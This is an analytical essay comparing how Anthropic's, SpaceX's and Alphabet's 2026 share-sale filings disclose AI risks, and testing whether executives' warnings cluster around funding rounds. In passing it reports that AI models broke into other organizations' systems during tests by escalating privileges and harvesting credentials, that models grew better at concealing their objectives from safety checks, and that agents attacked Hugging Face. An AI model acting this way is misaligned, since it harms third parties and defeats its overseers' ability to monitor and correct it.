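A warning about a risk gives a company less legal protection once the problem has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders go ahead with a lawsuit against Alphabet. The company had found a security problem in its social network, Google+, but kept referring investors to a warning that such problems might occur. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells readers not to treat its examples of past events as a statement about which risks have already come true. The company's lawyers may have had cases like Alphabet's in mind.

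Readers learn little from the number of risks a company lists, so it is more useful to look for warnings specific to that company, especially about things that have already gone wrong.

### Anthropic's 90 pages of risks

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, with a long section on risk factors, though much of that length is ordinary for a first listing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's first listing. But Meta listed in 2012, when it was still called Facebook. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 words, though few people see quantum computers as a threat to human survival. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a professor who studies first listings, notes that companies commonly list a sprawling set of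 risks.

Some of the content is unusual. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in a listing.

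That sentence is still mild by Anthropic's standards. In it, Anthropic reports that people have concerns but doesn't say whether it shares them or how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

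If Mowshowitz is right, this counts against the theory that Anthropic warns about extinction to impress investors. The prospectus was the one document every serious buyer had reason to read, and the company seems to have toned down the warning there. Its lawyers may have insisted on the cautious wording, but they would have had less reason to if the bankers had thought a stronger warning would sell more shares.

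Anthropic was more direct about what its models can already do. It wrote that its most capable models had shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want to build chemical, biological or other weapons. It added that people had already got around its safeguards and might do so again. Investors could read the first statement as evidence of a powerful product, but they would probably see the second only as bad news.

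Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, according to Mills, a model found a password and used it to gain administrator privileges. It then collected more login details, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to escape oversight.

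Other warnings concern Anthropic's ability to supervise its own technology. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. If a model misbehaved while doing this work, it could introduce flaws into the next model. Anthropic also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure how well they behave "may decline as a result". Separately, it warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

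### What caution costs

Anthropic also told investors that its safety positions had made it political enemies. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

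Anthropic also listed its own warnings as a risk, because its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Less than three weeks later, the nonprofits that sued five AI developers did almost exactly that.

The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that Anthropic used to have little to lose by talking about existential risk, because naming the danger helped it stand out from its competitors, but that in a prospectus managers are making a legal statement to people who may sue them. This argument is fair for the break-ins and the failed safeguards. It is weaker for extinction, because nobody would be alive to sue and few investors seem to consider the possibility when they value shares.

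Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial firm Siebert, said in September 2026 that he was "far less worried about AI ending humanity" than about security and operational failures. He cited CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its market value after it sent out a faulty software update. According to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), investors can do little about the end of civilization.

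If most investors think like Malek, the famous sentence about humanity probably had little effect on the share price. The incidents where models got into other organizations' systems should have mattered much more, since they are the kind of failure he worries about. Disclosing them is also better evidence of Anthropic's candor than that sentence is, although its lawyers would have worried about leaving them out.

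The prospectus contains other unflattering facts that a private company could have kept to itself. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts think many of them were using Claude's answers to train competing models. Fortune reported that Anthropic updated the filing a week after the first version, with figures showing that its growth had slowed and its costs had jumped. OpenAI published nothing comparable when it announced its private round in March.

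Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that Anthropic counted harms only when they might become costs to the company. His register of 103 AI risks includes the loss of skills among people who rely on AI too much, which he found Anthropic hadn't mentioned. But US law requires companies to tell investors what could hurt their investment, so any prospectus will seem too focused on the company when judged as a list of dangers to the public.

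### Rockets, regulators and "Spicy" mode

Critics say the amended prospectus that SpaceX filed on June 1, 2026, contains almost nothing about biological weapons, AI cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. In May, before the first public version appeared, a group that included the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards sent investors a letter about "unpriced risks" at xAI, including its poor safety record, according to the advocacy group Encode.

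The first eleven pages of SpaceX's risk factors support the critics. They don't mention biological weapons, and they use the phrase "loss of control" to refer to rockets flying back over populated land. "AI deception" appears once, in a long list between sycophancy and consumer protection. The pages discuss the risk that hackers could attack SpaceX's satellites, computers or suppliers, but not the risk that hackers could use Grok, xAI's chatbot, to carry out attacks.

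The risk factors continue after those pages, so SpaceX may discuss these dangers later in the filing. But the pages include a long passage about the legal and social problems AI could cause the company, where a reader would expect at least a mention of these dangers.

The risks SpaceX describes there mostly involve governments. It names the EU's AI Act and new AI laws in California and New York, which could raise its costs or delay its products. The California law is largely about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, but SpaceX doesn't mention those risks.

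SpaceX can be quite frank about the problems it does disclose. It acknowledged that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could produce explicit, abusive or exploitative material. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) shows that the warning about "Spicy" mode was already in the May version. SpaceX also disclosed investigations and class actions over allegations that people had used its AI to make nonconsensual sexual images of adults and sexual images of children. It said such inquiries had already caused it to lose access to some markets. Like Anthropic's account of the break-ins, these warnings are informative because they are specific and partly about things that have happened.

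SpaceX's lawyers were evidently willing to describe catastrophes when they involved space. The company warned that its rockets could kill people on the ground, and that a cyberattack on its satellites could start a chain of collisions that makes whole orbits unusable.

The missing warnings are odder because Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has been calling AI a threat to humanity for years. Perhaps the company and its lawyers didn't think investors needed to weigh this risk, or perhaps they thought a warning would put buyers off.

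SpaceX may have disclosed little about xAI on any subject. Four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds linked to labor unions, complained to the SEC that the company had not disclosed that most of xAI's cofounders had left. SpaceX had also left out a post in which Musk said that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) notes that the group owns no SpaceX stock and had already criticized Musk's control of the company. Still, the departure of a laboratory's founders is ordinary business news, so if SpaceX left that out, its silence about biological weapons may be weak evidence of its views on AI danger.

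### Alphabet's sales pitch

When Alphabet announced its share sale at the start of June, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, presented to investors. Pichai called AI "the most profound platform shift of our lifetimes". He said demand for Google's AI exceeded supply and that Gemini now powered all 13 Google products with more than a billion users each. According to the transcript Google published, neither mentioned catastrophic risk.

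The presentation did touch on some of the subjects that worry Anthropic, but as good news. AI-powered cyberattacks came up because Google had launched a security product to stop them. Pichai said that Google's programming tools were processing more than three trillion tokens a day, and that this created "a powerful feedback loop to improve our current and future models". Anthropic published its warning that AI might soon build its own successors in the same week. Both companies were describing AI that helps make better AI, though Anthropic's version was much more dramatic.

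One of Pichai's claims was specific enough to check. He told investors that he expected Google to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but in August the model was still months behind schedule. Pichai may not have foreseen the delay, but it shows that even a company with enormous profits can make an overoptimistic claim about its AI while selling shares.

Because this presentation is a sales pitch, it is fairer to compare it with the opening of Anthropic's prospectus, which also presents the company at its best, than with the risk factors. In the opening, Anthropic grouped AI with "the most consequential technologies in human history" and said that, if people managed it well, it could speed up science and bring cures for major diseases within reach. Anthropic expected AI to change the economy more than electricity or the internet had.

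These claims are at least as bold as Pichai's, but Anthropic's pitch also discusses the dangers of AI. The Associated Press article *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that the company presented its own listing as a step toward reducing those risks. Anthropic seems to regard its concern about safety as part of what it is selling. Alphabet did not use safety this way, apart from the security products it sells to customers.

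Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't pursue this. Anthropic also warned that its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the safety measures they need. Investors reading the prospectus could therefore see rapid model improvement as both the company's best hope and one of its main dangers.

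### What annual reports leave out

The list of risks in Alphabet's annual report is the fairest comparison for the two prospectuses. An established company that sells more shares can refer buyers to the list in its annual report instead of writing a new one. False or incomplete annual reports can also lead to lawsuits and criminal charges.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports by over 7,000 companies listed in the United States. The study searched the reports for words such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". Companies were supposed to describe their most significant risks in one section and their main business in another, so where these words appeared indicated whether a company treated AI as a danger, a product or both.

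| Reporting year | Companies that mentioned AI anywhere | Companies that mentioned AI as a risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 51% | 43% |

Most of the growth in risk warnings came after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2024, 26% of the companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. A bank or property company with no AI products may still worry that criminals will use AI against it. It may also have seen other companies adding such a warning and decided that leaving it out would look careless.

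The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The ten largest technology companies averaged 17 sentences about legal risks, 11 about competition and 8 about harm to society. None of the 50 disclosed anything about dangerous AI capabilities or people losing their jobs to AI.

The large technology companies also tended to blame others for possible harm, such as customers who misuse a model. When they did mention flaws in their own AI, they usually did so in vague or hypothetical terms. Meta gave a warning that could apply to almost any company using AI, saying that there were "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI" and that AI might not improve its products or profits.

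Google had published a policy for handling dangerous capabilities before Alphabet filed this report. The company was therefore discussing these dangers with people who follow AI safety, but the researchers found no mention of them in what it told shareholders. Companies only have to report risks that matter to their business, and Alphabet may have thought these dangers were too unlikely to affect its profits. Studies of climate change and cybersecurity have found that companies often said too little about these risks in their annual reports until regulators pressed them.

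These reports cover 2024, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems. Alphabet may have disclosed more since then. The researchers searched for AI-related words, so they could have missed a warning that used other terms.

### Who needed the money?

Anthropic wrote much more about catastrophic risk than SpaceX or Alphabet did. If dependence on investors were the reason, SpaceX should have resembled Anthropic, but its warnings look more like those of a large technology company. The figures the companies gave investors make this harder still to explain by funding:

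| Company | Cash and short-term investments | Recent cash flow | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $131 billion in June 2026 | $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 | At least $637 billion of computing commitments over several years |
| SpaceX | $15.9 billion in March 2026 | $1.0 billion from operations in the first quarter of 2026 | $10.1 billion of capital expenditure in the same quarter |
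| Alphabet | $127 billion in March 2026 | $174 billion from operations over twelve months | $180 billion to $190 billion of capital expenditure planned for 2026 |

SpaceX needed money most urgently. At the rate it used cash in that first quarter, it would have run out in a little over five months, although it could have borrowed or cut spending. Anthropic had slightly more cash than Alphabet and could have postponed its listing, but it was still far from independent. Its commitments were almost five times its cash, and outside estimates were even higher: Mills put them at $750 billion and Mowshowitz at about $800 billion. A developer with commitments that large needs either very rapid growth or more money from investors.

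So the company that most needed to keep investors happy said little about AI catastrophe, while one with money in the bank said a lot. This rules out a simple pattern in which dependence on investors always leads to more warnings. It doesn't show that needing money makes a company quieter, since these are only two companies and they differ in many other ways.

AI accounted for 76% of SpaceX's capital expenditure in the first quarter and had an operating loss of $2.5 billion, so someone buying the shares was largely paying for data centers. This weakens one possible explanation for SpaceX's silence, that most of its revenue comes from its older business.

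Anthropic may have warned more partly because it knew more. It tests its models for their ability to help make biological weapons, and once it had worrying results, its lawyers would have had trouble leaving them out of the prospectus. xAI has published little evidence of comparable testing. The law punishes a company much more readily for hiding a danger it knows about than for failing to look for one, so a developer that tests carefully will tend to have a more alarming prospectus, however it pays for the tests.

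Timing may have mattered too. SpaceX and Alphabet addressed investors in June, before the July attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents could cause serious trouble outside a laboratory. Anthropic's lawyers were writing in October, when ignoring the risk would have looked reckless.

OpenAI's prospectus should help separate these explanations when it appears. OpenAI depends on investors more than Anthropic does, has no older business to protect, and has published many cases of its own agents misbehaving. Risk factors like Anthropic's would fit both the funding explanation and the idea that companies disclose what they have found. Risk factors like SpaceX's would weaken both explanations.

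## Do promises and warnings cluster around funding rounds?

Following one company over time avoids some of the problems of comparing different companies. Dario Amodei has been worried about AI since before Anthropic had any investors, so if he warned more just before share sales than at other times, his beliefs alone would not explain the difference. The same reasoning applies to Sam Altman at OpenAI.

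### Two years of statements and money

Anthropic closed a $3.5 billion round on March 3, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $3.5B at $61.5B valuation to advance its AI research* (2025). Anthropic (2025) announced a $13 billion round on September 2, 2025. A $30 billion round followed on February 12, 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion round on May 28 and set the price for its stock market listing on November 18.

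People usually count these five raises, but there were others. Amazon doubled its total investment in Anthropic to $8 billion around November 2024, and Google put in $1 billion about two months later. OpenAI's $40 billion round was in March 2025, according to The Stack's *Anthropic raises $30bn at $380bn valuation*.

In this timeline, "promise" means that the speaker mainly described benefits or future abilities, and "warning" means that the speaker mainly described harm.

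| Date | Company | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* | Mainly promise |
| November 2024 | Anthropic | Amazon invests another $4 billion | Raise |
| January 2025 | Anthropic | Google invests $1 billion | Raise |
| March 3, 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion round | Raise |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion round | Raise |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Altman says entry-level jobs are at risk | Mainly warning |
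| September 2, 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion round | Raise |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Altman forecasts an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Mainly promise |
| January 26, 2026 | Anthropic | Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* | Mainly warning |
| February 12, 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion round | Raise |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Altman predicts "a painful adjustment" | Mainly warning |
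| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion round | Raise |
| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic | Announcement about Claude Mythos | Mainly warning |
| May 5, 2026 | Anthropic | Amodei says automation could expand people's work | Mainly promise |
| May 26, 2026 | OpenAI | Altman says he was wrong about office jobs | Mainly promise |
| May 28, 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion round | Raise |
| June 1, 2026 | Anthropic | Confidential draft prospectus | Filing |
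| June 4, 2026 | Anthropic | Post *When AI builds itself* | Mainly warning |
| June 8, 2026 | OpenAI | Confidential draft prospectus | Filing |
| June 8, 2026 | OpenAI | Post *Built to benefit everyone: our plan* | Mainly warning |
| June 10, 2026 | Anthropic | Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Mainly warning |
| September 12, 2026 | Anthropic | Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Mainly warning |
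| September 12, 2026 | OpenAI | Altman rules out a 2026 listing, citing safety | Mainly warning |
| Early November 2026 | OpenAI | First $11 billion of a new round | Raise |
| November 18, 2026 | Anthropic | Prices its listing | Raise |
| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic | Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Mainly warning |

Some of the labels are debatable. OpenAI's June post has a cheerful title, but in it Altman and his chief scientist proposed an international body with the power to slow AI development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years before turning to its dangers. He also wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because it was helping to build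 its successors, which is both a warning and a capability claim.

### How likely is a coincidence?

Anyone who suspects Anthropic of timing its warnings to attract investors can find support in the table, which shows three warnings within the 90 days before a raise. Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* 17 days before the $30 billion round. Anthropic announced the dangers of Mythos 51 days before the $65 billion round, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared 67 days before the company priced its listing.

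But Anthropic raised money so often that most days fell in the 90 days before a raise. The 90-day periods before its five raises don't overlap, so they cover 450 of the 717 days from December 1, 2024, to November 18, 2026, or 63%. If three warnings were published on random days, the chance that all three would fall in these periods is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about one in four. For six warnings, the chance would still be 6%.

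If the Amazon and Google investments are counted as raises, a statement is even more likely to fall shortly before a raise by chance. Every day from the start of October 2024 to March 3, 2025, was then within 90 days before a raise, and the share of such days in the whole period from October 2024 to the listing rises to 66%.

The three warnings are also a selection. Anthropic published three others in the table, two in June and one at the end of November, and none of them came within 90 days before a raise. Counting all six over the two years to November 30, 2026, gives these results:

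| Period checked | Share of days covered | Warnings expected by chance | Actual warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before a raise | 21% | 1.2 | 1 |
| 90 days before a raise | 62% | 3.7 | 3 |
| 180 days before a raise | 98% | 5.9 | 5 |
| 14 days after a raise | 9% | 0.6 | 3 |

Anthropic's best-known warnings were no more common before its funding rounds than chance would predict. The 180-day period matches the six months over which Lang and Lundholm saw listed companies increase their disclosure, but it can't show clustering here because it covers all but three of the days before the listing.

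The last row is weak evidence of clustering, though it looks much more striking. If the six warnings had come on random days, three or more would have fallen in the two weeks after a raise only a little over 1% of the time. It is easy to think of an explanation, such as executives speaking more freely once they have the money. But nobody predicted this pattern in advance, and anyone who tries enough different periods will eventually find one that fits. Two of the three warnings also appeared in the same week, so they were hardly independent.

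The 90-day periods before each of OpenAI's three large rounds cover less of the calendar, about 38% of the time up to Anthropic's listing. Two of the four OpenAI warnings in the table fell in those periods, and chance would predict one or two.

### When does a raise begin?

These calculations date each raise to the day the company announced or priced it, but investors decide earlier. On January 30, 2026, four days after *The Adolescence of Technology* appeared, Weber and Renbarger (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Throwdown on AI Safety Almost Got Lost* that Anthropic was closing in on a valuation of $350 billion. Two weeks later it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, including the new money. If the January figure excluded the new money, the price didn't change between the report and the raise, and the essay probably had little effect on it.

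The May round is even harder to date because $15 billion of the $65 billion was money that large cloud companies had already promised, including $5 billion from Amazon (Fortune, 2026). An essay published in April could not have persuaded anyone who had signed by then.

Amodei's warnings also became more urgent over the same two years in which Anthropic's raises became larger, but two things that both grow over time will appear related even if neither affects the other. Amodei says the evidence changed. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous AI would behave. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalled that Anthropic had at first asked only for transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take. By the time he wrote the essay, he wanted the government to be able to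 block a model that failed safety tests. Following one company over time therefore doesn't control for changes in what its founder knows, even though the founder stays the same.

### The hopeful essay

People who believe the warnings are sincere often mention *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei wrote while Anthropic was raising money. The essay is mostly about how much good AI could do, such as curing diseases. If talk of catastrophe were the best way to attract investors, we would expect him to have emphasized the risks instead. Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion in Anthropic the month after the essay came out.

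Amodei's hopeful essay about a technology that could transform medicine is a fair objection to the idea that Anthropic always warns when it needs money. It doesn't show that he ignored investors, who might well have liked it. The January 2026 essay was alarming and also came just before a raise. If both hope and alarm count as evidence that these essays are sales pitches, no essay could contradict that theory.

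Investors' priorities could have changed between the two essays. In October 2024 they may have needed convincing that AI would be useful. By 2026 Anthropic's sales had shown that it was, and a reputation for care may have mattered more to them. Weber and Renbarger suggested in January that customers and investors might be rewarding Amodei for his approach to risk, but they offered this as a hope and gave no evidence of what any investor thought.

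In *The Adolescence of Technology*, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. He discussed AI that escapes control, misuse by terrorists and governments, and mass unemployment. He also wrote that the filter Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons adds about 5% to the cost of running its models, an expense investors are unlikely to welcome.

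### Did executives soften their warnings about jobs?

In May 2026, some reporters noticed that AI executives seemed to be softening their warnings. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, wrote that the two chief executives were abandoning their predictions of mass unemployment as they prepared to take their companies public. If so, they were making AI sound less threatening before selling shares, which is nearly the reverse of using fear to raise money.

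The change in Altman's statements is fairly clear. In June 2025 he warned that entry-level jobs were at serious risk. On May 26, 2026, he told the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he was "delighted" to have been "pretty wrong" about the effect on office work, but that the losses might still come. OpenAI filed its draft prospectus 13 days later.

But Altman hadn't softened his tone before OpenAI's largest funding round. In March 2026, the month OpenAI closed its $122 billion round, Fortune (2026) reported his warning that the next few years would be "a painful adjustment". If he later changed his tone to please investors, he must have thought buyers of listed shares would mind the warning more than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank did. That is possible, because a listing also brings scrutiny from small investors, politicians and the press.

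Amodei's change is much less clear. Throughout 2025 he had said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, describes an Anthropic event on May 5, 2026, where Amodei sat beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Amodei said that if AI did 90% of a job, the other 10% would expand to fill people's time, and they would get about ten times as much done. Almost immediately, he added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption".

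Part of this hopeful message wasn't new. In January, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei had already distinguished in *The Adolescence of Technology* between companies that use AI to do the same work with fewer people and companies that use it to do more with the same number. He wanted Anthropic to steer its customers toward the second choice. That same month, he predicted large job losses at the World Economic Forum in Davos (Fortune, 2026). He seems to have held both views in January and stressed the more comfortable one to bankers in May.

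Others at Anthropic also kept warning about job losses. In the week of Altman's reversal, and days before the $65 billion round, cofounder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labor on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). On June 10, nine days after Anthropic filed its draft prospectus, Amodei wrote of "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts. He proposed wage insurance and, if the losses proved permanent, a basic income funded by taxes on companies like his or on investors' profits.

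Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) still included Amodei among the executives who had softened their views at the end of June, almost three weeks after that essay. The claim that executives went quiet about jobs ahead of their companies' stock market listings therefore fits Altman reasonably well, but for Amodei it rests mainly on one remark taken without its caveat.

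Altman also had reasons unrelated to investors to change his forecast, though the evidence on jobs could have justified a change in either direction. The Yale Budget Lab, a research center, found no significant change between the release of ChatGPT and March 2026 in the mix of occupations or in how long people in jobs highly exposed to AI stayed unemployed, according to Fortune. But technology companies had laid off more than 115,000 people by late May, nearly as many as in all of 2025, and several blamed AI.

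Politics may have mattered as well. Axios linked the softer tone to both the coming listings and growing public hostility to AI. Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei had either changed his mind or found gloomy talk too damaging during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Both executives were also talking to the heads of banks, who can buy a lot of AI but probably don't want to tell their many office workers that it comes from a company that expects to replace them.

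Investors might not even prefer the softer message. If AI replaces half of entry-level office workers, some of the wages employers save could go to the companies that supply the AI, so a prediction of those job losses is also a prediction of AI sales. Altman therefore had some reason to keep making that prediction if he wanted OpenAI to look as valuable as possible.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

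On September 11, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, saying it would be "an ill-advised moment" to do so "given everything happening with safety" (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). He also said that even a 10% risk of AI causing human extinction by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, though he didn't know how anyone could estimate such a risk (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'*, 2026).

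OpenAI could postpone its listing without running short of money, because it had its March round to draw on and could go back to private investors in the autumn. The delay was therefore a less costly signal of concern for safety than giving up one of the largest share sales in history would have been. It may have hurt employees and early investors more than the company, because they would have to wait to sell their shares on an exchange. Altman said he was "happy" to do the safety work as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

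OpenAI also had financial reasons to delay its listing. In late June, *The New York Times* reported that the company was leaning toward listing in 2027. One of its main concerns was that SpaceX's shares had jumped after its listing and quickly fallen back. Markets were also unsettled, partly because of war with Iran. Altman gave safety as the reason about two and a half months later, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He may have meant it by then, but the company was probably going to wait anyway, and citing safety made it look better than citing a weak market would have.

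His argument about control is harder to dismiss. He said OpenAI needed to be free to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders. A private company with a few large investors may find that easier than a publicly traded one. If he is right, depending on the stock market would discourage caution, even if depending on private investors does not.

### One weekend in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, the same day Altman's interview appeared. Anthropic was about two months from listing, while OpenAI had just postponed its listing. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's proposals within days. Musk's SpaceX had listed in June.

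The heads of three companies at very different points in their fundraising took a similar position at almost the same time. A shared cause is more likely than three separate fundraising plans, and there were several possible ones. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack and said a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. An Anthropic researcher had resigned on September 8 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Lawmakers were also calling for new rules.

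A common cause doesn't prevent each company from benefiting. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had just had two profitable quarters in a row, was preparing to go public, and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Anthropic was therefore making investors a very large promise while Amodei warned the public. A timeline of essays includes only the warning, although the promise was aimed more directly at people who might buy shares.

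Altman's remarks came about two months before OpenAI closed the first part of its autumn round, so they too count as a warning before a raise. If he meant them to impress investors, there is little sign that they worked, since OpenAI had to accept a lower valuation than it sought. But the valuation might have been even lower without them, and investors had many other worries that autumn.

### After the money arrived

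If Anthropic had been using warnings to sell shares, it should have had less reason to issue them after the sale. Before ringing the opening bell at the stock exchange on November 19, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make sure AI systems were safe, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). On November 30 he published the second part of his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI could improve itself.

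Anthropic's CEO also revealed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it better from theft and to improve its alignment. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had forced the delay. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable.

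Twelve days after the pricing is too soon to say that the warnings outlasted the need for money. Anthropic's staff also still held most of their shares, because employees other than the founders could sell at most 10% on the first day of trading. But a company trying to support its share price would not normally announce that its next product is late.

The measures Anthropic offered alongside its warnings demanded more of the company over time. The Next Web complained in June that calling for international coordination requires no sacrifice, and a proposed law does require nothing of a company until legislators pass it. In September Amodei gave outside evaluators lasting access to the company. In November he announced a delay he called "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

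A cynic could say that Anthropic put off its most expensive step until investors had paid, but the money may also have made the step affordable. At the exchange, Amodei said the listing had made the company financially stronger and that this "only strengthens our resolve". If the money did make the step affordable, the need for investors had been keeping Anthropic from taking expensive precautions, though not from issuing warnings. It would help to know whether Anthropic decided on the delay before or after it sold the shares.

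### How to test it properly

Researchers would need to collect every public statement each company made about AI's abilities or dangers over several years, including interviews, speeches, blog posts and testimony. The famous essays are a poor sample because people remember the ones that seem well timed. Researchers should also keep funding announcements separate, because counting them would automatically make promises cluster around funding rounds. Anthropic, for example, called itself the leading AI platform for businesses and developers in a September 2025 funding announcement.

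Someone would then remove the dates, names and mentions of recent events from each statement, and readers who didn't know when or where it appeared would score it. They should score promise and warning separately, because many statements contain both. At least two people should score each statement so the researchers can see how often the readers disagree, as they probably would about OpenAI's June post.

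Researchers need to be as careful with the dates of raises as with the statements. They should count a raise as running from the first serious talks with investors until the money is committed, which may take months. Companies rarely publish the starting date, so researchers might have to use the first news reports of talks or ask investors. They should also choose which periods to compare before they see any scores. Otherwise they could find a cluster like Anthropic's three warnings in the two weeks after a raise and treat it as a pattern when it could be chance.

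Model releases complicate the timing further. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, a day before *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In its March 2025 funding announcement, the company also mentioned that it had just launched a new model. A developer with a powerful new model has new capabilities to promote, new dangers to describe and a good opportunity to raise money, all within the same few weeks. Researchers would therefore have to compare model releases that came shortly before a raise with releases that didn't. They would need to do the same for major accidents, new laws and regular events such as the Davos meeting, which ended just before Amodei's January essay.

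Google, Microsoft and Meta can show how much companies talk about AI in response to news when they aren't selling shares. In early 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted a "new renaissance" that would come with a difficult shakeout, much like the mix of hope and pain Altman described in March. If Anthropic's warnings increased by half before its funding rounds and Google's increased by half in the same weeks, the news would explain the increase better than the funding. Researchers would have to treat Google differently from June 2026 onward, because Alphabet was then selling shares too.

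Such a study would also need many more statements than the timeline contains. If Anthropic warned about 1.8 times as often per day in the 90 days before a raise as at other times, about 75% of its warnings would fall in those periods, instead of the 63% expected by chance. Researchers would need roughly 120 independent warnings to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and probably even more because warnings tend to come in bunches. They could allow for the bunching by shifting all the raise dates by the same random number of weeks, many times over, and counting how often the shifted dates match the warnings as well as the real ones do.

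Anthropic's listing may make the test easier, because the company has raised enough that it might not need to sell shares again for some time. That would give researchers the long stretch without a raise that 2025 and 2026 lacked. OpenAI still depends on private rounds and will face most of the same news. If Anthropic's warnings fade during 2027 while OpenAI's continue, funding will look like a more plausible cause.
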